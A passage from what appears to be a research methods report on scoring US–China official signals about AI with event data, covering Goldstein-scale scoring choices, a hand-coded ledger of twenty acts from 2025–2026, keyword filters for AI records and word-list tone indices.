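- **Sum:** S = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- **Mean:** M = S ÷ n
- **Net cooperation by quad class:** verbal cooperation minus verbal conflict, and separately material cooperation minus material conflict, using counts of events instead of their values
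- **Normalized score:** R = 1,000 × S ÷ N, where N is the number of events the dataset holds for all countries in that period

In a hypothetical week, the US and Chinese governments sign one agreement (+8), one of them imposes a sanction (-8), and they exchange twelve criticisms (-2 each). The dataset holds 1,000 events worldwide. In a second version of the week, the governments do the same things, but six of the criticisms go unreported because editors give the space to an election elsewhere.

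| Score | Full reporting | Six criticisms unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | -24 | -12 |
| Mean | -1.71 | -1.50 |
| Net verbal cooperation | -11 | -5 |
| Net material cooperation | -1 | -1 |
| Normalized, per 1,000 events | -24 | -12 |

The sum gives more weight to types of events that are reported more often. The agreement and the sanction cancel out, so the -24 comes entirely from the criticisms, and half of it disappears when news coverage drops. Replacing the detailed values with those of the main categories barely changes the result (-24.5), although it halves the sanction's score. Cancellation also hides events. Schrodt and Gerner point out that a month of conflict followed by reconciliation can add up to about zero, the same as a month in which nothing happened.

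The mean is steadier when coverage changes, but it can rise when hostile events are added. If the sanction had been the week's only event, the mean would have been -8. Adding twelve angry criticisms of that sanction raises the mean to -2.46, which makes the relationship look better. The mean also doesn't show how many events it summarizes.

Quad-class counts avoid the dispute over how far apart to space event types on a scale, because each event counts once. They also separate verbal events from material ones, which helps here because the missing criticisms leave only the material count unaffected. But the usual grouping puts an agreement under verbal cooperation, where its single point has little effect next to the many criticisms. A sweeping ban and a minor one both count as one act of material conflict.

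Normalizing, the usual remedy for a growing news supply, would keep the score at -24 if the dataset recorded twice as many events of every kind. It does nothing about the election, because the total number of events stayed the same and only the share about China and the United States fell. (Duplicate reports are a separate problem, which can inflate all four scores.)

### Scoring each direction separately

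The scores so far combine the two governments' actions. Suppose Washington imposed the sanction and made three of the criticisms, and Beijing made the other nine. The agreement is a joint act, so it appears once in each direction.

| Direction | Events | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States toward China | Agreement, sanction, three criticisms | -6 | -1.20 |
| China toward the United States | Agreement, nine criticisms | -10 | -1.00 |

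China was the more hostile side that week by the sum, but the United States was by the mean. Both rankings are arithmetically correct. They differ because the United States took one serious action while China made many milder statements, which add up in the sum but not in the mean. The directed sums total -16 rather than -24 because they count the agreement twice, so a researcher shouldn't compare a directed series with an undirected one.

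Missing reports also distort a directed score more. If all six unreported criticisms were Chinese, China's sum would rise from -10 to +2 and its mean from -1.00 to +0.50. China would appear to have turned friendly although its behavior had not changed. In a test of whether pressure is followed by cooperation, this could easily look like a concession.

### What the long US–China series show

The Political Relations Index (PRI) is a directed monthly score built from GDELT. In *For Better or Worse, In Sickness and in Health*, Golley, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) describe how it is built for Australia and China and mention similar indices for the United States, Japan and India. They keep only events in which one government acts toward the other, and combine the positive and negative Goldstein values into one monthly figure. They then regress the logarithm of that figure on the share of events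 whose descriptions mention trade, and keep the residual, which is the part that trade news does not explain.

That filter suits their question, whether political relations affect exports, because a tariff affects exports by definition. A study of AI signals should leave the filter off, because it could remove much of the news about chip controls. The formula also takes a logarithm, which is undefined for zero and negative numbers, so anyone using it has to decide how to handle months in which conflict outweighs cooperation. Golley and colleagues say that dividing the trade count by all events removes the effect of growing media coverage. But the division adjusts only the trade count, so if the index is a sum, some of that growth probably remains.

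The China Story's *China and the Quad countries* reports the index from 2010 to 2020 for China's relations with Australia, India, Japan and the United States. The US–China index varied the most. It rose from 1.3 in 2010 to 2.5 in 2012, then fell by more than half during Barack Obama's second term. In 2017 and 2018, each country's score toward the other dropped, with China's falling further. After a recovery in 2019, both scores reached their lowest point of the decade in 2020, when China's score toward the United States fell below zero for the first time in the period.

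The general decline is believable because it agrees with what else is known about those years. China's steeper fall could mean that Beijing became more hostile than Washington did, or that Washington expressed hostility through a few rules and Beijing through many statements, as in the invented week. The China Story says that it normalized the index but gives no formula, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

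Explanations for individual turns in the curve also need care, because it is easy to find a reason for a turn after seeing it. The China Story attributes the decline in Obama's second term partly to China's removal of presidential term limits, which came in March 2018, more than a year after he left office. *Geopolitical Turning Points and Macroeconomic Volatility* uses a different index with the same initials, the monthly Political *Relationship* Index, which comes from Chinese government and media coverage, not from GDELT.

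In *The Fluctuation and Background Analysis of Geopolitical Relations*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) added up the Goldstein values of GDELT's US–China events for each month from 1979 through 2016, with separate totals for positive and negative values. They compared American actions toward China with Chinese actions toward the United States under six American presidents. American hostility toward China was weakest under Carter and Reagan. It grew under George H. W. Bush, eased under George W. Bush and in Obama's early years, and worsened late in Obama's presidency. On this evidence, the downturn began before Donald Trump took office.

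Comparing directions within one presidency is sensible because both governments' scores then come from roughly the same supply of news. Shen and colleagues found more months of very high conflict in the American direction and more months of very low conflict in the Chinese one. They inferred that the United States produced few but large conflict events and China many small ones, but monthly sums cannot show this. Four criticisms and one sanction both total -8, so testing the inference requires looking at the individual events.

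Shen and colleagues also measured persistence with the Hurst exponent, which is above 0.5 when a high month tends to precede another high month and below 0.5 when it tends to precede a low one. Over periods of up to about four years, it was 0.73 for American behavior toward China and 0.76 for American conflict alone. They link the four-year span to presidential elections. Chinese conflict toward the United States persisted for only about 16 months (0.69) and tended to reverse over longer periods (0.37). If the same holds for AI, a researcher shouldn't treat two hostile months in a row as two separate decisions.

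Later work with GDELT added Russia to the comparison, using twelve monthly series from 1992 to 2016, one for cooperation and one for conflict in each direction between each pair of countries. Before September 2001, the most frequent and intense exchanges were between the United States and Russia. Afterwards, those between the United States and China slightly exceeded them. Cooperation outweighed conflict in all three pairs in both periods, but the ratio of conflict to cooperation between the United States and Russia rose from 33 to 59 percent. The United States and China behaved similarly toward each other in conflict, but after 2001 the United States was more likely than China to send strongly cooperative signals. The same work also tested whether one country's behavior helped to predict another's. It ran dozens of tests and marked results as significant at levels as loose as 20 percent,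 so chance alone would produce many significant results.

Cooperation outweighs conflict in the US–China scores despite the countries' rivalry, probably because of what news agencies report. Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* counts 1,772,126 US–China events from January 1979 to April 2026. The most common types, according to *Event Types* by PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics, are consultations (+1), public statements (0) and expressions of intent to cooperate (+4). Officials meet and promise to cooperate even when relations are poor, so the average score is normally positive and only changes in it are very informative.

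Routine reports also outweigh single acts in this dataset, which holds about 3,100 events for an average month. If the mean score of those events were +1, one additional sanction scored at -8 would lower it by 0.003. A chip ban would noticeably change the mean only if it drew many reactions.

### One value for every chip rule

Critics of the scale object most to its use of a single value for each type of event. Stoehr and colleagues show the problem with NAVCO, a hand-coded dataset of 112,089 events from violent and nonviolent campaigns. "Fight" and "mass violence" both score -10, but the average "fight" event caused 9 casualties and the average "mass violence" event caused 42. The scale also ignores who acted and against whom. In export policy, adding a few obscure companies to a licensing list and cutting off a whole class of AI chips would both count as sanctions and score -8.0.

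Stoehr and colleagues instead propose a statistical model that sorts events into five ordered levels of intensity, using the actor, the target, the Goldstein value and the number of casualties. It did better than measures that used the Goldstein scale alone. Much of the levels' meaning comes from casualties, which a chip export rule does not cause. A comparable measure for AI would need some other quantity, such as the value of the exports affected or the number of companies that lose access.

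Defenders of fixed values can reply that the exact values hardly matter once there are enough events. Schrodt and Gerner tested this on the Middle East from 1979 to 1995, using a statistical procedure to sort months into seven phases of political behavior. The procedure placed 85.6 percent of months correctly with Goldstein's weights and 94.4 percent with simple event counts. It reached only about 60 percent on shuffled data, which suggests that it was detecting a real pattern. They also had a program search for better weights. It found many sets that divided the period equally well, and on average these had no correlation with Goldstein's.

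This is strong evidence that small errors in the values do little harm in such data. *Trade under Tensions* (Chevalier, Crozet and colleagues, 2026) gives some further reason to keep minor events, since its monthly GDELT measure includes them and still helps to explain trade. The size of the estimated effect is very uncertain, though. Depending on the specification, a one-standard-deviation rise in tension is equivalent to a tariff of between 0.06 and 8.19 percent.

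But the Middle East result is weak support for a cooperation and conflict score. If raw counts work best, most of the useful information is in how much the press reported, not in whether the acts were friendly. In a war zone, more news usually means more fighting. Between Washington and Beijing, a summit and a new round of sanctions both produce a burst of news and would look the same in a count. Schrodt and Gerner warn that the places they studied are more violent and better covered than most. When others applied Goldstein's scale to West Africa, where coverage is thinner, accuracy was about 75 percent, compared with about 90 percent in the Levant.

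The reply is even weaker when there are few events. Suppose that the true severity of acts with the same code varies around the table's value with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the typical error in a mean of *n* events is 3 ÷ √n. For 900 events that is only 0.1, but for four events it is 1.5, which is larger than the gap of 0.2 between the two governments' means in the invented week. There may well be only four official signals on AI in a month. More events help only if the errors cancel. If each year's chip rules are broader than the last, a fixed score of -8.0 will miss the trend no matter how many events there are.

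In the invented week, a routine listing might score -3 and a sweeping ban -10. The American mean would be -0.20 with the listing or -1.60 with the ban, against -1.00 for China, so the score given to one rule determines which government appears more hostile. A researcher with a small series should therefore grade each restriction by hand, using written criteria set in advance, and recompute the scores with a milder and a harsher value for every grade. If the choice of value changes how two months rank, the researcher should publish the list of events for those months instead of scores.

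## Separating AI events from the rest of US–China relations

No standard dataset marks which events concern AI, so researchers have to identify them first. CAMEO and PLOVER code the type of action but not the technology involved. A ban on AI chips therefore gets the same code as a ban on cotton, and a monthly score based on these codes doesn't distinguish between them.

Companies add to the difficulty. Nvidia, the largest American maker of AI chips, sells products that the US government restricts. If Chinese technology firms stop buying them, an event record that names only the companies doesn't show whether the firms found something better or the Chinese government told them to stop.

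### Finding the AI records

Event records contain codes rather than text, so a filter for AI events has to use the text of the linked article. The simplest filter keeps a record if the article contains a term from a list, such as "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A program that ignores capitalization and word boundaries will also match the "ai" in "Taiwan", "Shanghai" and "said".

A short keyword list misses chip rules that use export-law phrases such as "advanced computing". Adding "chip" and "Nvidia" catches those rules but also picks up events unrelated to AI. In November 2026, for example, China's foreign ministry dismissed spying allegations in a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive as "a smear", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article uses many AI terms, but the ministry's statement was not about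 AI.

GDELT's knowledge graph tags each article with themes from a fixed list, which can serve as a second filter. But a theme applies to the whole article, while an event usually comes from one sentence. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, has one sentence on AI safety. The rest covers trade, drugs, migration, online fraud and Taiwan. If the article passes the filter, Xi Jinping's warning about Taiwan enters the AI series as a hostile event.

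Reading the article solves this problem but takes time. A trained classifier, like the models that POLECAT uses to recognize event types, is a compromise. Its input should be the sentences around the event instead of the whole article, and its training examples should include near misses like the Nvidia scandal. A language model with written instructions can do the same job without training.

### What happens when AI is two percent of the record

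Any of these filters can have high accuracy and still produce a bad series, because AI is a small part of US–China relations. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 US–China records, of which 200 concern AI, and a filter has a recall of 90 percent and wrongly keeps 3 percent of the other 9,800 records. It keeps 180 AI records and 294 others. It has classified 97 percent of all records correctly, but its precision is 38 percent (180 ÷ 474), so most of the records in the resulting series are not about AI.

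The false records also pull the score toward the general state of relations. If the true AI records average -3 on the Goldstein scale and the false ones average +1, the filtered series averages -0.52, and a researcher would report mild friction where there was serious conflict.

The share of AI records changes from month to month, and the precision changes with it:

| AI records in 10,000 | Passed correctly | Passed wrongly | Precision |
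|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 299 | 13% |
| 200 | 180 | 294 | 38% |
| 600 | 540 | 282 | 66% |

The true number of AI records grows twelvefold from the first row to the last, but the number that pass the filter grows only 2.4 times, so most of a real surge would be missing from the filtered count.

A researcher can correct the count by estimating the number of AI records as (*F* - *wN*) ÷ (*r* - *w*), where *F* is the number of records passed, *N* the total, *r* the recall and *w* the share of other records wrongly passed. In the example this gives (474 - 300) ÷ 0.87 = 200, which is right. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in *w*. If the filter passes 4 percent of the other records and the researcher still believes it is 3, the estimate is 313. The formula also corrects only the count and doesn't identify which of the 474 records are not about AI.

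The filter is better used to choose which articles to read. At two minutes per article, reading all 10,000 would take about 333 hours, while reading the 474 takes 16. Reading lets researchers remove the false records but does not recover the 20 relevant ones that the filter missed. Those are hard to detect, because a random sample of 500 rejected records would contain about one. The first filter should therefore be loose, with a long word list and a low threshold.

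### Whose acts count

After collecting the AI records, the researcher needs a rule for which company acts to count. A workable rule is to count a company's act only if a government ordered, licensed, blocked or publicly addressed it, and to record that government as the source of the event. Other company acts go into a separate file.

Some cases are easy to classify under this rule. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This doesn't count, because it is one company accusing another. David Sacks made the same accusation on television on 28 January, which does count because he was the White House's AI adviser at the time.

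The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had recently pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. A government acted, so the event passes the first part of the test. But the measure affected users everywhere, and "linked to China" does not necessarily mean that the Chinese government did the hacking, so the event belongs in the file of doubtful cases and is not scored.

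The hardest case is a purchase that doesn't happen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under license. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his explanation that they were trying to build their own chips. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written after the May summit, thought the Chinese government was holding up the purchases. If they are right, the delay was one of China's more important acts of the period, but it has no date and no document records it.

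Only a ministry's own words should count as a threat from that ministry, so predictions in state media should be left out. For example, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were predicting in July 2026 that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI.

Only some mineral export controls count as AI signals. China imposed rare-earth controls in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, so those belong in the companion series on the whole relationship. The controls of 9 October 2025 qualify because they required case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses.

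### Twenty acts, January 2025 to November 2026

The ledger below was coded by hand using these rules. Each value is the score of the closest act in Schrodt's 2007 table, where a refusal scores -4.0. An asterisk means the coder inferred the target. The last column is a judgment of how much the sending side gave up or risked. It is low if that side gave up little, and high if its own companies lost large sales or it risked serious retaliation.

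| Date | Source and target | Act | CAMEO type | Value | Quad class | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Jan 2025 | US to China* | "Diffusion rule" limits AI chip exports worldwide | 16, Reduce relations | -8.0 | Material conflict | Medium |
| 15 Jan 2025 | US to China | Adds the AI developer Zhipu to its export blacklist | 16, Reduce relations | -8.0 | Material conflict | Low |
| 28 Jan 2025 | US to China* | Sacks accuses DeepSeek of copying | 11, Disapprove | -2.0 | Verbal conflict | Low |
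| 9 Apr 2025 | US to China | Requires a license for Nvidia's H20 chip | 16, Reduce relations | -8.0 | Material conflict | High |
| 14 Jul 2025 | US to China | Promises to license the H20 after all | 03, Intend to cooperate | +7.0 | Verbal cooperation | Medium |
| 17 Sep 2025 | China to US* | Tells firms to stop buying an Nvidia chip (date of press reports) | 16, Reduce relations | -8.0 | Material conflict | Medium |
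| 9 Oct 2025 | China to US* | Mineral controls covering advanced chips and military AI | 16, Reduce relations | -8.0 | Material conflict | High |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Joint | Deal in Busan on minerals and chipmakers | 05, Diplomatic cooperation | +8.0 | Verbal cooperation | Medium |
| 8 Dec 2025 | US to China | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200, for a fee | 03, Intend to cooperate | +7.0 | Verbal cooperation | Medium |
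| 15 May 2026 | Joint | Beijing summit agrees to hold an AI dialogue | 03, Intend to cooperate | +4.0 | Verbal cooperation | Low |
| 20 Sep 2026 | Joint | AI talks in New York | 04, Consult | +1.0 | Verbal cooperation | Low |
| 20 Sep 2026 | US to China | Proposes mutual alerts about AI incidents | 02, Appeal | +3.4 | Verbal cooperation | Low |
| 20 Sep 2026 | US to China | Keeps chip controls out of the talks | 12, Reject | -4.0 | Verbal conflict | Low |
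| 25 Sep 2026 | Joint | State visit: AI dialogue and incident channel | 05, Diplomatic cooperation | +8.0 | Verbal cooperation | Low |
| 10 Nov 2026 | US to China | Bessent expects to exchange testing methods | 03, Intend to cooperate | +4.0 | Verbal cooperation | Low |
| 16 Nov 2026 | US to China* | Restricts remote access to AI chips | 16, Reduce relations | -8.0 | Material conflict | Medium |
| 17 Nov 2026 | China to US | Ministries vow countermeasures | 13, Threaten | -4.4 | Verbal conflict | Low |
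| 19 Nov 2026 | China to US | Xi asks for coordination on AI safety | 02, Appeal | +3.4 | Verbal cooperation | Low |
| 19 Nov 2026 | US to China* | Trump rejects regulation that would "stifle" the technology | 12, Reject | -4.0 | Verbal conflict | Low |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Joint, per the US | Leaders agree to keep humans in military decisions | 03, Intend to cooperate | +4.0 | Verbal cooperation | Low |

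Several rows required a choice between dates. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) puts the Beijing meetings on 14 and 15 May and the White House's fact sheet on 17 May. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on AI only on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ledger uses 15 May, the last day of the meetings, because the later dates are when the same act was announced.

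Other rows required a judgment about how much was agreed. The two governments published matching commitments after the September state visit, so that row gets the value of a formal agreement, though a strict coder would require a signature and give it +4.0. The understanding on military AI gets +4.0 because only Bessent has described it as an agreement. Xinhua reports that Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, but reports no joint commitment. The understanding is also only partly new. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader and covers all major military actions.

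Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies shortly before the September talks. The ledger leaves out the signing because two governments that sign the same general text are not necessarily signaling to each other.

### How often the two governments signal

The 20 acts are spread unevenly over 23 months. Fourteen months have no entry, and half of the acts fall in September and November 2026. A monthly average of AI signals would therefore be undefined for most months. A researcher could instead average by quarter, or follow what happened after each act.

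These counts are a lower limit because the ledger records prominent acts, not every act reported by a fixed list of official sources. It omits several other American blacklistings from 2025, and a month with no entries may still have had many acts.

The imbalance between the two sides needs the same caution. Eleven rows are American, four are Chinese and five are joint. This is surely partly because Washington restricts trade through published rules, while Beijing often gives companies private instructions that become public through the press, if at all. The September 2025 order to stop buying an Nvidia chip is in the ledger because journalists heard about it, and there may have been other orders that they didn't hear about.

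Restraint is even harder to observe. When Washington issued its rule on remote access, critics were asking why the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, the delay was a cooperative act that nobody could have coded at the time, and China may not have known about it.

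### Where the scale gets the order wrong

Six restrictions in the ledger score -8.0, although they differ widely in scope and effect. The H20 license requirement closed off a product line, and Nvidia told investors it could cost the company up to $5.5 billion. The blacklisting of Zhipu cut off one developer and some of its affiliates. The Biden administration announced the diffusion rule a week before leaving office, and its successor dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with the main requirements.

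The positive scores are even less reliable. The Busan deal and the September state visit share the highest value in the ledger, +8.0. In Busan, China promised to effectively eliminate its mineral controls and to end retaliation against American chipmakers, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The September visit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents would qualify. By mid-November there was no public word on who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is strange to rank this channel above permission to buy powerful chips, which gets +7.0.

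The same dialogue also scores four times. The leaders agreed to hold it in May (+4.0), officials talked in September (+1.0), the leaders established it five days later (+8.0), and Bessent looked forward to it in November (+4.0). That adds up to +17.0 for one channel, enough to cancel two chip controls. News data would make this repetition worse. By 29 September, a Chinese spokesperson had said that Beijing was willing to keep up exchanges through the dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), and a machine coder could easily add another +4.0 for that.

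It helps to record what each promise led to. Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026). The New York talks came about 18 weeks after the summit. An event scale doesn't score delays, but columns for the promised and actual dates would show them.

The two American concessions on chips, which score +7.0 each and +14.0 together, have a similar problem. The H200 offer came with a charge on each sale, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) calls a "chip tax", and few orders followed, by Bessent's account. The ledger includes a positive score for Washington's offer but no row for Beijing's apparent refusal to take the chips.

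No row in the ledger counts as material cooperation, mostly because concessions are entered as statements on the day they are announced. China did suspend its mineral controls, and Washington did approve H200 sales, as DigiChina's contributors note. Separate rows for those actions would put two events in the material class and add another +14.0 to the total. Either choice is defensible, provided the researcher treats restrictions the same way and doesn't score both a rule's announcement and its entry into force.

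The cost column is probably the most useful for judging intentions. Of the eleven acts in 2026, ten were cheap, and the exception was a restriction. This pattern fits Reiter's argument that governments avoid tying their hands, and it makes the friendlier scores of 2026 weak evidence that either government's goals have changed.

### One meeting, two answers

A net score can hide the mix of cooperation and refusal in a single meeting, as it does for the New York talks. Bessent proposed that each side warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most wanted to reopen, were not up for discussion. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China had not said whether it accepted the proposal. The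 three rows for that day sum to +0.4, although Washington had told Beijing fairly clearly where it would and would not cooperate.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination on AI safety. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust".

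The sentence belongs in the ledger only if that word is *globalist*, because opposing *globalist* regulation means rejecting the kind of shared international rules that Xi had called for in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Opposition to *robust* regulation would be a statement about policy in general, with no foreign target. The ledger includes the row on the assumption that *globalist* is correct, which a researcher should check against a recording.

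Two reasonable coding decisions can change the total for November 2026 from hostile to friendly. The month's six acts sum to -5.0 as coded. Leaving out Trump's remark raises the sum to -1.0, and also treating the understanding on military AI as a formal agreement raises it to +3.0.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

The ledger has no row for a November session of the AI dialogue, although both governments had promised one. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's statement that the first session took place within the September trade round. The White House then said the next exchange would take place by November, and Beijing said it would take place in November.

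On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later nor Bessent's interview on the 20th mentions a session. The leaders certainly discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the governments may regard that conversation as the promised exchange. A separate session in November is unconfirmed, though officials may have met without announcing it.

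A careless coder could still wrongly record a session of the AI dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) appeared on 11 November, but it reported a speech Bessent had given the day before. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials met by video on 13 November, but as the new Board of Trade.

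The opposite mistake, reading the silence as a cancellation, would distort the score more. The coder would enter "halt negotiations" at -6.5, when a quiet working-level session would have scored +1.0. Until one of the governments says what happened, the right entry is a blank with a note.

### When "AI" became "SI"

A keyword search for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" can miss American official texts from 2026 because the vocabulary changed that year. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or "SI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts on the September visit side by side. The search would find only the Chinese sentences, because the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S.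 AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

Filtering by keyword could badly distort the American scores in the ledger. Five rows from 25 September onward include the United States as a source: the state visit (+8.0), Bessent's speech (+4.0), the chip rule (-8.0), Trump's remark (-4.0) and the understanding on military AI (+4.0). Their mean is +0.8. Suppose a filter searches the official sentences that announce each act for "AI", "artificial intelligence" and the usual chip terms. Of these five rows, only the chip rule would pass, and the American mean would fall to -8.0. The Chinese statements would all pass. A reader of the filtered series would conclude that Washington had stopped talking about cooperation on AI in the same week that it agreed to a dialogue.

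The problem is smaller for news-based filters, because reporters translate the term back. Sputnik wrote "artificial intelligence" in its report on Bessent's speech, and AsiaOne explained the new term beside the quotation. This is awkward for researchers, because official texts are the better source in almost every other respect.

Adding "SI" to the list can produce false matches, because the letters also stand for the International System of Units and, in a search that ignores capitals, for the chemical symbol for silicon, which is a particular problem in a study of chips. It is safer to count "SI" only when it is in capitals and the document spells the term out somewhere. The list also needs both "super intelligence" and "superintelligence", since newspapers use the second spelling, and the Chinese terms 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) and 超级智能 (superintelligence). Translation adds further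 variants. Anadolu Ajansı rendered Trump's term as "üstün zeka", which machine translation might turn back into English as "superior intelligence".

Even the longer list would miss some sentences. Bessent, for example, used neither term in a sentence about testing "advanced models before their release" and keeping human judgment in command of "this technology". The filter should therefore search the whole document for AI terms first, and a person or a classifier should then pick out the relevant sentences.

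Before the renaming, "superintelligence" usually meant a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, and many writers still use it that way. A researcher who adds the term should run the longer list over the whole period, including 2025, and compare the results with those from the old list month by month. If the two series match until September 2026 and then diverge only on the American side, the renaming explains the gap.

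## Scoring official statements

Once a researcher has collected the statements that concern AI, each one needs a score. The methods range from counting words to asking a language model to apply a codebook, and they can give very different results for the same text. This invented statement by a Chinese spokesperson, 40 words long, is a fair test for them:

> China firmly opposes the unfair US controls on AI chips. These controls harm companies in both countries. China is willing to hold talks on AI safety and welcomes cooperation. If Washington adds new controls, China will have to take countermeasures.

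The spokesperson blames Washington for the existing controls, offers talks on safety and threatens a response to any new controls. A good method should detect all three and keep them separate.

### Word lists and tone

The simplest method counts words from a positive list and a negative list. Tone is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total number of words in the text. For example, a 40-word statement with four positive words ("willing", "safety", "welcomes" and "cooperation") and three negative words ("opposes", "unfair" and "harm") has a tone of (4 - 3) ÷ 40 = +0.025, which is slightly friendly. GDELT's tone score for news articles works in much the same way.

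That result depends on two doubtful choices in the word list. "Safety" counts as positive because it is a pleasant word in ordinary English, but here it only names the subject of the talks. "Countermeasures" is missing because general-purpose lists rarely cover the vocabulary of trade disputes. If the researcher removes "safety" from the positive words and adds "countermeasures" to the negative ones, the tone becomes (3 - 4) ÷ 40 = -0.025, which makes the statement slightly hostile.

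Better word lists would fix some of these errors, but tone would still differ from stance, the position a speaker takes toward a particular target. In May 2008, a member of Congress introduced a resolution of condolence to China for the "grave loss of life and vast destruction" of the Sichuan earthquake. A word list would score that phrase as very negative. Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024), in *U.S.-China Tension*, classified 2,067 congressional bills on China by hand and rightly counted this one as friendly.

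The mismatch can also make a hostile statement look friendly. In April 2021 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a Russian minister's refusal to help the United States "contain China". The spokesperson, Zhao Lijian, praised Russia's position and accused "certain countries" of stirring up discord. *When Words Move Money* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score war-related statements from -3 to +3, and the model gave this exchange +3. That score is reasonable as a measure of warmth toward Russia, but in a US–China series it would record an attack on the United States as the friendliest possible signal. A stance score therefore needs a named target, as an event record does.

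### A word-list index of US–China tension

Word lists are more useful on thousands of articles than on one statement, because a few misread words matter less. Rogers and colleagues used them to build the US–China Tension index from seven American newspapers. An article counts if it contains at least one term from each of three groups: names for the two countries, contentious issues between them, and words that suggest tension.

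To choose the terms, the researchers took about 4,000 random articles that mentioned both countries, and six research assistants picked out just over 900 that discussed rising tension. Three clustering programs found the words typical of those articles. The researchers removed a few terms, including "virus", "bar" and the surnames of Chinese leaders, because they brought in unrelated stories. For each newspaper and month, they divide the number of matching articles by the total number of articles. They then put these shares on a common scale across newspapers, add them up and set the average for the whole period to 100. The series runs from January 1993 to September 2023 and peaks in March 2020, when Washington was blaming Beijing for the pandemic.

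Rogers and colleagues checked the index against sources other than newspapers. They searched 318,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with investors, for tension words within ten words of "China", "Chinese" or "Beijing". The share of calls with a match correlated with the quarterly index at 0.735. The share of United Nations resolutions on which the two governments voted differently correlated with the yearly index at 0.70.

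The earnings calls are good evidence that the index tracks what executives worry about, although the two measures share a list of tension words. The UN votes don't depend on a word list, but the index and the disagreement in votes both rose after 2015, and any two rising series will correlate. Comparing year-to-year changes would be a stricter test. Matching indices for American tension with Japan, Canada, Britain and Russia are more convincing evidence, because they did not follow the same path as the index for China, and the one for Japan declined. The rise in the index for China is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of newspapers becoming gloomier in general.

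Rogers and colleagues also split the index in two. One part uses tension words that suggest new barriers, such as "sanction", "forbid" and "blacklist", and it stayed high throughout the trade war of 2018 and 2019. The other uses words such as "risk", "pressure" and "accuse", and it jumped in August 2008 and March 2020, when disputes brought no immediate barriers. They call the second part "uncertainty" and find that it had the stronger link to falls in American companies' investment. The name is a little loose, since an accusation may involve no uncertainty. For a study of signals, the split is closer to one between actions and words, but only roughly, because an article about a threatened sanction would still contain the word "sanction".

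The index can't replace scoring official statements. An article quoting the invented statement would probably raise the index, and the statement's offer of talks would not lower it. The index also doesn't separate American hostility from Chinese hostility. In the Hoover Institution's recorded workshop *U.S.-China Tension* (2024), Bo Sun explains that the index is meant to capture public concern about the relationship. Sun also mentions versions by topic, which separate technology and national security from trade. The technology version would be a useful background series for AI.

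### Wordscores and Wordfish

Political scientists developed Wordscores and Wordfish to place party manifestos on a scale, usually from left to right. The same methods can place ministry statements on a scale from hostile to cooperative without anyone judging individual words.

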